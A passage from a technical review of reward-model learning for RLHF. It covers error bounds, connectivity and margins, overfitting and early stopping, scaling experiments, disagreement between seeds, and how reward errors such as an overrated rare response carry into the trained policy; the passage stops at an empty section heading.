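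A small divergence doesn't guarantee accurate score gaps. Mistaking a preference probability of 50% for 51% puts the gap off by 0.04, but mistaking 98% for 99% puts it off by 0.70. Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses whose rewards are fairly close.

### How much of the slowness is real

Luo and colleagues also assume a smooth reward and a ReLU network, and their bound on the squared reward error falls as $n^{-\beta/(d+2\beta)}$, up to logarithmic factors. This exponent is half of Sun and colleagues' when $\alpha=1$. With smoothness 2 and ten dimensions, halving the bound takes 128 times as much data, compared with 11 times under Sun and colleagues' rate. The difference arises mainly because Luo and colleagues' proof uses looser estimates of the approximation and estimation terms.

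The dependence on dimension is harder to remove. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) derives a rate for a reward model that also estimates how much opinions vary, and notes that it matches Charles Stone's 1982 minimax rate for regression. A minimax rate is the best rate that any method can guarantee over a class of functions. Sun and colleagues' exponent at $\alpha=1$ gives the same rate in squared form. Guaranteeing a faster rate requires assuming more about the reward than smoothness.

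The usual candidate is low intrinsic dimension. If the embeddings of real text lie near a 10-dimensional surface in the 4,096-dimensional space, and the rate depends on the surface's dimension, then halving the bound takes 11 times as much data. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and responses usually lie on such a surface, and Luo and colleagues cite work on regression and transformers with this kind of data.

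This is a plausible reason why reward models learn from so few comparisons, but the theorems above do not use it, since both give rates in terms of the full embedding dimension. The reward must also vary smoothly along the surface. Changing one digit can make a correct calculation wrong while barely moving its embedding, and a reward that changes this abruptly has low smoothness. With smoothness 0.5 instead of 2, halving the bound takes 2,048 times as much data even in ten dimensions.

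### Linear rewards are much easier

If the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the exponential dependence on dimension disappears. Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the fitted weights, using a norm that measures its effect on the compared pairs. Written in terms of score gaps, their Lemma 3.1 states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat g_i-g_i\big)^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{d+\ln(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n},$$

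where $g_i$ is the true reward gap in the $i$-th comparison, $\hat g_i$ is the fitted gap and $C$ is a constant. Twice as much data halves the bound, whether there are ten features or 4,096.

The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the gaps the class allows. Where the slope is small, a large change in the gap barely changes the choice probability, so labels carry little information about the gap. $1/\gamma^2$ is about 91 if the largest gap is 2 and about 22,600 if it is 5. This is a worst case in which every pair has the largest gap, so typical errors should be much smaller. A standard large-sample approximation for logistic regression gives an expected preference KL of $d/(2n)$, which is about 0.02 nats for 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons.

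The guarantee covers the pairs that annotators compare. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, no matter how many comparisons there are. The loss of a pessimistic version, which lowers the scores of poorly covered responses, shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

They also prove that the fitted weights converge when developers split rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did. But the $n$ in this bound is the number of rankings, so splitting a ranking of nine responses into 36 pairs isn't as good as collecting 36 independent comparisons. Fitting the probability of the whole ranking at once makes better use of the data. In simulations with three features and up to 500 rankings, it gave smaller errors than splitting, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine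 than of four.

### The gap for nonlinear rewards

For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound with an extra term that depends on how sharply the reward curves as the weights change. This term is zero for a linear reward but otherwise does not shrink as $n$ grows. They left open how to obtain a bound that goes to zero.

Later work has closed this gap for predicted rewards. Sun and colleagues and Luo and colleagues give vanishing bounds for particular families of networks. Pukdee and colleagues bound the error in reward differences for any class of bounded rewards that contains the true one, and *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar bound on the expected loss. These results don't guarantee that the weights can be recovered from comparisons, and in general no theorem could, because swapping two hidden units in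 a network changes the weights but not the rewards.

It remains an open question whether ordinary training reaches the required solution. Luo and colleagues and Pukdee and colleagues assume an exact minimum of the training loss, while Sun and colleagues assume a near-minimum. The error bound also vanishes only for a suitable class of reward models. When the class does not contain the true reward, Pukdee and colleagues add terms for the misfit, which do not shrink with more data.

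### Connectivity and margin

Pukdee and colleagues' bound depends on a quantity they call connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs determine the rewards of the responses on which the model will be tested. For two score functions $f$ and $g$ in the class, let $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_g$ be their score gaps on a pair. The connectivity is

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g\in\mathcal{R}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}\big[f-g\big]},$$

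where the variance is over responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. If two functions agree on every comparison but differ on the test responses, $\lambda$ is zero and no amount of data can tell them apart. The earlier example with four responses shows how connectivity depends on both the data and the class. A, B, C and D contain 1, 0, 3 and 2 correct facts, and the test covers all four equally:

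| Model class | Pairs compared equally often | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Any four scores | A–B, C–D | 0 |
| Any four scores | A–B, B–C, C–D | 0.78 |
| Any four scores | All six pairs | 2.67 |
| One weight times the number of facts | A–B | 0.8 |
| One weight times the number of facts | B–C | 7.2 |

When scores are unrestricted, comparing all six pairs gives 3.4 times the connectivity of comparing neighbours in a chain. A model with only one weight to learn needs just one pair, and B–C is the better choice because those two responses differ by three facts instead of one.

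Theorem 6.7 then bounds the average squared error in the gaps between test responses. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\lambda\, c}\left(\hat{\mathfrak{R}} + K\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}\right),$$

where $c$ is again the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed gaps, and $K$ depends only on the cap on the rewards. The Rademacher complexity $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}$ measures how well the class can fit random labels. To compute it, one assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each training pair by coin flip, finds the function in the class whose score gaps best match those signs, and averages the match over many sets of flips. For a linear class with capped weights it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving this bound takes four times as much data, not twice as much as in Zhu and colleagues' result. That is the price of covering nonlinear classes as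 well.

A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever the error in its score gap is smaller than the true gap, which Pukdee and colleagues call the margin. If the average squared error is 0.04, then by Markov's inequality the error is 1 or more on at most 4% of pairs. If 90% of test pairs also have a true gap of at least 1, the model ranks at least 86% of them correctly. Theorem 6.8 is this argument with the threshold, here 1, chosen to give the best bound.

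This result doesn't contradict Sun and colleagues' advice to compare responses with similar rewards, because large reward gaps make ranking easier but are harder to estimate precisely. Luo and colleagues study a related margin assumption, that the best response is rarely only slightly better than the next best. They measure regret, the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest learned score. Without the margin assumption, halving their bound on regret requires the squared reward error to fall by a factor of eight. That factor approaches two as near-ties become rarer.

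Pukdee and colleagues tested the roles of margins and connectivity using their 16 random vectors. Replacing the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which widens the smallest gaps, made the reward model more accurate, especially with little data. In another test, they kept the true reward fixed and varied whether losing responses tended to have low or high scores. Both extremes led to low connectivity and poor accuracy. High connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy, however. They attribute this to the bound describing the worst case in the class, but small margins are a likelier reason. Choosing the losing responses to raise connectivity helped when margins were large, but not when they scaled the true reward down to make margins small.

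*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, which contains these tests, also measures connectivity on real preference datasets. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) applies the same analysis to datasets where the winner is the best of several sampled responses.

### Why more capacity can hurt

Once the class contains the true reward, enlarging it does not reduce the approximation error further. Luo and colleagues note that there is then no reason to add width or depth for a given amount of data. Extra functions can only raise the Rademacher complexity and lower the connectivity, which is an infimum over pairs of functions in the class.

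The extreme case is a network that memorises each label separately. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A to B, and the training data contains one label for this pair. The network sets a score gap of size $g$ in favour of whichever response won. The label is A with probability 0.8, so the fitted gap is $g$ with probability 0.8 and $-g$ with probability 0.2. Averaging over both cases gives an expected preference KL of

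$$\ln(1+e^{-g}) + 0.32\,g - 0.500,$$

where 0.500 is the entropy of the label. The training loss is $\ln(1+e^{-g})$ in either case:

| Size of fitted gap | Training loss (nats) | Expected preference KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 0.75 | 0.387 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 1.106 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 2.700 |

A network with a gap of zero has learned nothing and always predicts 50%. With a gap of 5, the network fits its training label almost perfectly, but its expected preference KL is 1.11 nats, nearly six times that of the zero-gap network. Most of that comes from the 20% of cases in which the label goes against the majority, where the divergence is 3.5 nats. A gap of 0.75 gives a lower expected KL than either, since even one label carries some information.

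The memorising network also has almost no optimisation error, because its training loss is close to the lowest possible. For a class this large, training further towards the minimum makes the reward model worse, so stopping early can help. This fits reports that the test loss of reward models can rise after the first pass through the data. A cap on score gaps limits the damage similarly, but it also prevents the model from representing strong preferences.

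*Iterative Data Smoothing* changes the labels instead. Zhu and colleagues train the model on the data and, after each pass, replace the hard labels of 0 or 1 with probabilities based on the model's predictions. Pairs with many comparisons get enough updates to reach the right score gap, while a pair with a single comparison moves only a little before its label softens, so its gap stays small.

A network with enough capacity to memorise its training labels won't necessarily do so. It uses most of the same computation for similar responses, so fitting one label also changes the predictions for others, and conflicting labels on similar pairs partly cancel out. Bounds based on the size of the class don't include this effect, and for a reward model with billions of trainable weights they may guarantee nothing even when its predictions are good. In a simulation by Luo and colleagues with 16,384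 training comparisons, regret fell and then rose as the networks became wider and deeper, but a broad range of sizes came close to the best result.

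## Experiments that vary the size, data and training of reward models

The networks in the simulation by Luo and colleagues started from random weights, but language reward models start from pretrained networks. A larger pretrained network has usually learned more about language, mathematics and code before it is trained on any comparisons. If it then predicts preferences better, its model class may contain a better approximation to the true reward, but it may also need fewer comparisons or be easier to train. Varying size alone can't separate these explanations, so it helps to compare experiments that vary size with others that keep the network fixed and change the data, the training method or the random seed.

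### A gold reward model as the target

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human annotators with a gold reward model, whose scores define the right answer. This 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao et al. trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and used the rest to measure validation loss.

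They also tested how useful each proxy was for choosing responses. In best-of-$n$ sampling, a policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. With $d$ as the square root of the policy KL, the average gold reward of the chosen responses closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The gold reward rises to a peak of $\alpha^2/4\beta$ and then falls. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$ and reached higher gold rewards, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Gao and colleagues left out two models with fewer than 3 million parameters because they barely beat chance.

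With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even the largest proxies had a loss close to that of random guessing. Above that threshold, proxies of every size improved, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need much less data to cross the threshold, although Gao and colleagues caution that this contradicts some of their other internal results.

A small dataset also means few training steps, so a control experiment tested the two separately. Training for four passes over the same comparisons instead of one left the gold reward unchanged. One pass over four times as many comparisons, which takes the same number of steps as the four passes, did substantially better, so in this case the proxies were limited by too few comparisons rather than too little training.

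The results are less informative about preference probabilities. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, so the training loss favoured infinitely large gaps between the two responses' scores. Gao and colleagues rescaled the proxies' scores afterwards to fit the gold model's probabilities, which corrects the overall scale but not errors in individual gaps. None of the proxies had the same architecture and size as the gold model. A proxy that did could represent the gold reward exactly, so its errors could come only from limited data or imperfect training.

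### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. Each proxy then chose from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached at any number of candidates, measured in standard deviations above the policy's average.

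Their theory treats the gold reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $K$ be the policy KL allowed and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. No method can then raise the average gold reward by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term comes from counting responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a new prompt. Nothing is known about the rest, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. With a perfect ranking of the $2pM$ relevant responses, a policy can at best choose the top one, and the expected maximum of $m$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the mean.

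The measured gains flattened in much the same way. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, Aouad and colleagues fitted a straight line to the gain as a function of each of four quantities:

| Gain plotted against | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | 0.992 |
| $\ln M$ | 0.990 |
| $\sqrt{M}$ | 0.803 |
| $M$ | 0.571 |

Fits with $\ln M$ and $\sqrt{\ln M}$ are hard to tell apart because $\sqrt{\ln M}$ is nearly a straight line in $\ln M$ over this range. Going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 0.42, and going from 30,000 to 300,000 raises it by 0.34. For the two larger proxies, the fit with $\sqrt{\ln M}$ was significantly better. The pattern also held when the labels were sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them, although $\ln M$ then fitted the smallest proxy slightly better.

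The formula's good fit doesn't confirm the theory behind it. In the theory, comparisons carry no information about responses that nobody has compared, but every test response was new, so the proxies must have improved by generalising, which the theory represents only through $p$. The formula also grows without limit, whereas the measured curve must eventually level off, because the best of 8,192 normal draws is only about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean.

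The experiment doesn't separate the effect of data from the effect of training either. Each update used 600 comparisons, so the smallest run took one gradient step and the largest took 500. Some of the improvement attributed to data may therefore come from lower optimisation error. The control by Gao and colleagues makes that less likely to be the whole explanation, but their runs were not this short.

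### Fifteen million forum votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, studied scaling on a much larger set of human preferences. They collected about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as the winner. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for one pass, with the same learning rate and batch size, and measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets from other sources. The effect of more training data depended on both the test and the model's size:

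| Type of test | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial: spotting a deliberate flaw (3 sets) | Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls |
| Objective: picking the correct answer (6 sets) | No improvement on any set | Loss falls on two sets and rises on some harder ones | Loss falls on all six |
| Subjective: predicting human or GPT-4 judgements (3 sets) | No steady fall | No steady fall | No steady fall |

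Label entropy is usually unknown, but on the objective tests it is zero because the correct answer determines the label. The loss therefore equals the preference KL, apart from any mistakes in the answer key. On these tests, 15 million comparisons did not help the smallest model, but the largest kept improving.

This is strong evidence that size matters, but it does not rule out that some setting of 1.5 billion weights would do well. The models trained on forum votes, not on the correctness of answers to the test questions, so a small model might reduce its training loss by learning what forum users like without learning to check proofs. Training the same small model directly on objective comparisons would better test its capacity.

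The subjective results probably have a different cause, because even the largest model did not improve with more data. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the test annotators have different preferences, especially about style. Early in training, a model identified the winner 82% of the time when the winner was the longer answer, but 57% when it was the shorter. Further training mainly improved the second figure, so the models relied less on length. Relying less on length lowers the loss on forum votes but can raise it on a test whose annotators like long answers. After Wang and colleagues controlled for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on two of the three subjective sets, though more training data still did not help.

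They also compared data sources by training the 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Its accuracy on the RMB benchmark was 76.7% with StackExchange data, 66.1% with Quora and 59.5% with Reddit. The model class and number of comparisons were the same each time, so neither can explain the gap of 17 percentage points between StackExchange and Reddit.

A weak result from a small dataset also does not show that a network lacks capacity. When Wang and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 comparisons from the HelpSteer2 dataset, it identified the better answer on one adversarial test 78.9% of the time. When they trained it on the forum votes first and then on the same comparisons, it scored 86.6%. The network could therefore represent a better reward function than the one it learned from the 7,000 comparisons alone. With a dataset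 of 800,000 comparisons, the advantage of training on the votes first shrank from 7.7 points to 2.3.

### Why a power law does not reveal the limit

A scaling law may seem to show that the preference KL tends to zero. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, fitted one for a pretraining method called POLAR. Their model sees a reference response and two others, one of which comes from the same language model as the reference, and learns to give that one the higher score. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss, but the labels record authorship rather than human preference. For five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the validation loss closely followed

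$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. $R^2$ was 0.9886. The exponent is small, so the formula gives a loss of 0.424 nats for the smallest model and 0.373 for the largest. Halving the loss would take about 12 million times as many parameters.

The formula implies that the loss approaches zero as the model grows. But the loss can't fall below the entropy of the labels, which is positive here if two language models could have written the same responses. The law must therefore fail at some size. Adding a constant, or floor, gives formulas that fit the tested range almost as well. The table compares the published formula with two alternatives of the form $L = E + BN^{-b}$, with $B$ and $b$ chosen to match it at both ends of that range:

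| Parameters | No floor | Floor of 0.2 | Floor of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.424 |
| 224 million | 0.398 | 0.397 | 0.395 |
| 1 billion | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| 1 trillion | 0.278 | 0.296 | 0.322 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Within the tested range, the three curves never differ by more than about 0.003 nats. If the five models were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, an $R^2$ of 0.9886 means the measurements are typically about 0.002 nats from the published curve. We can't determine from five points with that much scatter whether the limit is 0, 0.2 or 0.3.

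Even a precise estimate of the floor would not determine the preference KL, because the label entropy is unknown. For example, a floor of 0.693 nats could come from evenly split annotators, with a preference KL of zero, or from the earlier 80% cycle, with a preference KL of 0.193 nats.

Extrapolation can also fail before the loss floor matters. When Wang and colleagues trained their largest model, the loss fell smoothly for about 12.6 million comparisons, then dropped suddenly as the gradients briefly spiked. A curve fitted to the losses before the drop would have predicted too high a loss after it.

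Experimenters can avoid the unknown entropy by sampling labels from a gold model's probabilities. Those probabilities are known for every pair, so they can calculate the preference KL directly. This would show how close a reward model comes to the gold model, but the entropy of human preferences would still be unknown.

### Written reasoning before a verdict

A scalar reward model computes its score in a single pass through a fixed number of layers. A generative reward model can write intermediate steps first, and each new token gives the network another pass that can use its earlier results. For instance, it can work through a long calculation line by line before judging it. In principle, this lets a network with the same number of weights compute functions that it could not compute in one pass.

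Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, compared training with and without written reasoning. Their model reads both responses, writes either a set of criteria or its own solution to the problem, and then names the better response. They first trained it to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct verdicts. These are its average accuracies on three benchmarks with 32 billion parameters:

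| Training | Full dataset | About 9,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 77.4% | 76.6% |
| Imitate reasoning, then verdict only | 77.8% | – |
| Imitate reasoning | – | 79.2% |
| Imitate reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 81.2% | – |

Reasoning improved accuracy with both datasets, but the models compared differed in more than the amount of computation. The reasoning examples contain information from stronger models that a one-letter verdict lacks. On the full dataset, the reasoning model also used reinforcement learning, while the others used ordinary supervised training.

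A second experiment comes closer to a direct test. Chen and colleagues used the same 14-billion-parameter network, dataset and training method throughout, and limited the network's reasoning to 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens in both training and testing. Accuracy rose with the limit, which suggests that a fixed network can use the additional steps. However, the network had already learned to reason at length, so a short limit may have cut it off before it reached a verdict. A model trained from the start to reason briefly might lose less accuracy under a short limit.

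Higher accuracy also doesn't mean a lower preference KL. Their reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the label and −1 otherwise. If annotators prefer A with probability $p$ and the model chooses A with probability $q$, the expected reward is

$$(2p-1)(2q-1).$$

For $p=0.8$, a model that matches the annotators gets an average reward of 0.36, and one that always chooses A gets 0.6. The reward therefore pushes the model towards certainty even when people disagree, which makes the preference KL grow without limit. A penalty for drifting from the starting model restrains this but does not make 80% the target. Supervised training on verdicts targets the right probability because it uses the same cross-entropy loss as scalar reward models.

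Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested whether more accurate judges also train better policies. They trained judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to agree with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge about pairs of short stories. At every size, judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the gold judge more often than those that gave only a verdict. But when the judges supplied preferences for online DPO, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge in seven of eight matched settings.

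Larger reasoning judges did not always lead to better policies. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the 8-billion judge led to a peak Elo rating of 1507 and the 14-billion judge to 1451. On the usual Elo scale, this 56-point gap means the higher-rated policy would win about 58% of comparisons. Each rating comes from a single training run, so the gap could be due to chance. With verdict-only judges, the larger judge did better, with a peak of 1719 for 14 billion parameters and 1549 for 8 billion. Larger judges also generally did better across all 16 matched configurations. In a fitted trend, doubling the judge's size went with 136 more Elo points for verdict-only judges and 116 more for reasoning judges.

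The advantage of verdict-only judges is also uncertain. As in RM-R1, the two kinds of judge differ in training as well as in whether they reason. The gold judge is a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may favor the same kinds of response as the verdict-only judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different, larger model to compare the best policies in two of the settings, it chose the one trained with the verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

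Their results for a single 4-billion-parameter judge are more informative about training. Before training on the gold labels, it agreed with the gold judge on 60.0% of pairs. Two methods that imitate written reasoning raised this to 60.7% and 64.7%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. All four versions had the same architecture and reasoned before answering, so the low scores were not caused by a limit on what the network could compute. An experimenter who tried only the first two methods could easily have mistaken the result for a lack of capacity.

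### Training for more than one pass

Developers often train reward models for only one epoch, or pass through the data, because the test loss can rise afterwards. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues reproduced this rise with a known target, a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, then trained proxy models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The test loss began to rise after one or two epochs of ordinary training. Cyclic preferences and conflicting tastes among annotators can't explain the rise, because the labels were sampled from the Bradley–Terry model.

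They prove a simple result about why stopping early can help. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score and all scores start equal. One gradient step on the whole dataset moves each score in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. A response with 730 wins and 270 losses moves 460 units, while one that has won its only comparison moves one unit. If training continues until the loss stops falling, the second response's score grows without limit, as in the earlier example with three responses. A network shares weights between responses, so the result explains the mechanism but doesn't predict the best time to stop.

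When Zhu and colleagues softened the labels after each epoch, the test loss kept falling. At the end of each epoch, they also returned to the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which may explain part of the improvement because it prevents some of the damage from later training.

Training for four epochs neither helped nor hurt the proxies in the study by Gao and colleagues. One likely reason is that their labels were never wrong. A network that memorises a sampled label sometimes learns that the worse response is better, but this can't happen if the response with the higher gold score is always labelled as better. The two studies also measured different things. Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by three makes it overconfident and can raise its test loss sharply, but best-of-$n$ sampling still picks the same responses.

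More recent work does not treat one epoch as a rule. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes it as common practice but cites several projects that did well with two or more, and reports training 120 reward models for one to three epochs. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned WorldPM on smaller preference datasets, they ran at least two epochs and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. Using validation loss to decide when to stop is safer than fixing the number of epochs in advance, because the best stopping point depends on how noisy the labels are and how often similar responses recur.

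### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

If reward models recovered the true reward, two of them trained on the same data would agree up to a constant for each prompt. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this directly. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which determined both the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. On held-out data from the same source as the training data, models of the same size were almost equally accurate:

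| Parameters | Summaries of Reddit posts | Helpfulness of a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations across the 25 models. When two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size. Two random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the models agreed more often than chance. Some disagreements may be between responses of nearly equal quality.

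Other results suggest that near-ties are not the whole explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues had reward models score responses that another reward model had chosen. Models from a different pretraining run scored these responses much lower than the model that chose them, while models from the same run scored them more favourably. The gap did not disappear as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

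Two models with the same architecture probably disagree because many of the reward functions the architecture can represent fit the comparisons about equally well, and the pretrained weights influence which one training finds. Limited capacity can't explain the disagreement, since both models can represent the same functions. Pukdee and colleagues would describe this as low connectivity for the responses where the models differ. We can also use disagreement to put a lower bound on error without knowing the true reward. If two reward models give score gaps of 0 and 2 for the same pair of responses, at least one of those gaps is off by 1 or more.

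Reward models can disagree even when they differ only in the last part of the network. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports an experiment with ten reward heads, the final part that turns internal states into a score. All ten trained on the same data on top of the same frozen 2-billion-parameter language model. On four groups of benchmark prompts, the variance of their scores for a given response ranged from 3 to 14. The heads also disagreed about differences between scores, so constant offsets don't explain all of the disagreement. If each head is a single linear layer, its training loss is convex and has no separate local minima. The disagreement would then have to come from stopping training early or from directions in the feature space that the comparisons leave undetermined.

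Averaging several reward models reduces the errors that vary with the seed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of five were more robust than single models, particularly when each member came from a different pretraining run, but errors common to all the members remained. For example, five reward models trained on the helpfulness data all gave a high score to a long-winded response that didn't answer the question. Models with the same architecture and data can all be wrong in the same way, so their agreement is much weaker evidence that a score is right than their disagreement is that a score is wrong.

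Agreement between reward models also depends on which responses they score. As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one of their reward models, the models' rankings of the policy's responses became less alike. Agreement fell most when the KL penalty was weak, which let the policy move further from its starting point.

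## How reward error passes into the trained policy

The preference KL is an average over the pairs that annotators compare. As a policy trains against the reward model, its responses gradually become less like the ones in those pairs and more like whatever the reward model scores highly. The same small preference KL can therefore lead to a good policy or a terrible one, depending on which responses the reward model scores wrongly and how a developer uses the scores.

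### The policy that a reward model produces

DPO relies on the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective. To derive that solution for a single prompt and penalty strength $\beta$, define

$$\pi_r(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\ln\frac{\pi_r(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$. Substituting this into the objective for any policy $\pi$ gives

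$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r).$$

$Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence on the right is zero only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ is the best policy. The identity also implies that if we train on a learned reward $\hat r$ when the true reward is $r^*$, the resulting policy $\pi_{\hat r}$ scores $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r}\,\|\,\pi_{r^*})$ below the best possible value of the objective under $r^*$.

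The exponential makes the policy very sensitive to large scores. At $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's weight by 7.4, and ten extra points by 485 million. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, describes RLHF as this exponential tilting and warns that it can amplify a misspecified reward.

### A small error on every response

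Suppose that, after adding a suitable constant, every learned score is within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward. Then $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is wrong by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$, and so is $Z$. Each response's probability is wrong by at most a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon/\beta}$, so the KL divergence between the two policies is at most $2\varepsilon/\beta$. When $\varepsilon$ is less than $4\beta$, Hoeffding's lemma gives a smaller bound of $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta^2)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the two bounds are 0.4 and 0.02 nats. Multiplying the second by $\beta$ shows that the error lowers the objective by at most 0.01.

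Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, find the same dependence when the learner also has to estimate the reward as it goes. In each round, their learner receives a prompt, samples a response from its current policy and observes a noisy numerical reward. Let $\zeta$ be the largest error of the best reward function in the class, measured over all prompts and responses. Over $T$ rounds, the total shortfall in the objective is at most a constant times

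$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[d\,\ln\frac{NT}{\delta} + T\zeta^2\right],$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $N$ is the number of functions in the class and $d$ measures how hard the class is to explore. The $\zeta^2/\beta$ lost in every round is the price of misspecification, and further rounds do not reduce it. The algorithm needs to know $\zeta$, or to try a range of values. Hong and colleagues also assume light-tailed noise and numerical rewards, and they leave learning from comparisons to future work.

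### A large error on one rare response

A low preference KL limits the average error, but the reward model can still have a large error on a response that annotators almost never see. Suppose all the true rewards are equal, and the reward model scores every response correctly except one, which it overrates by 10. The reference policy gives that response a probability of one in a million.

If annotators compare pairs drawn from the reference policy, this response appears in about two pairs per million. Annotators split evenly on each of these pairs, while the reward model predicts $\sigma(10) = 0.99995$, a divergence of 4.3 nats, so the response adds about 0.000009 nats to the preference KL. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons has an 82% chance of not including the response.

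At $\beta = 0.5$, the response's weight rises from one millionth to $10^{-6}\times e^{20} = 485$, while the other responses together keep a weight of about 1. The optimal policy chooses it $485/486$ of the time, or 99.8%. The outcome depends sharply on the penalty:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Factor $e^{10/\beta}$ | Probability of the overrated response |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 148 | 0.015% |
| 1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
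| 0.7 | 1.6 million | 61.5% |
| 0.5 | 485 million | 99.8% |

In this example every response is equally good, so the policy loses only variety. If the rare response were 5 points worse than the others and the reward model still scored it 10 points above them, the policy would be the same, but the average true reward would fall by 5. The error would still add only about 0.00002 nats to the preference KL.

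The formula gives the optimum, which training may not reach. Training reinforces responses that the policy samples, and the policy may never sample a particular one-in-a-million response. The danger is greater when the reward model overrates a style of response, such as long-winded answers, because the policy produces some of these from the start, and reinforcing the ones that score well makes the style more common.

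### When the right order is enough

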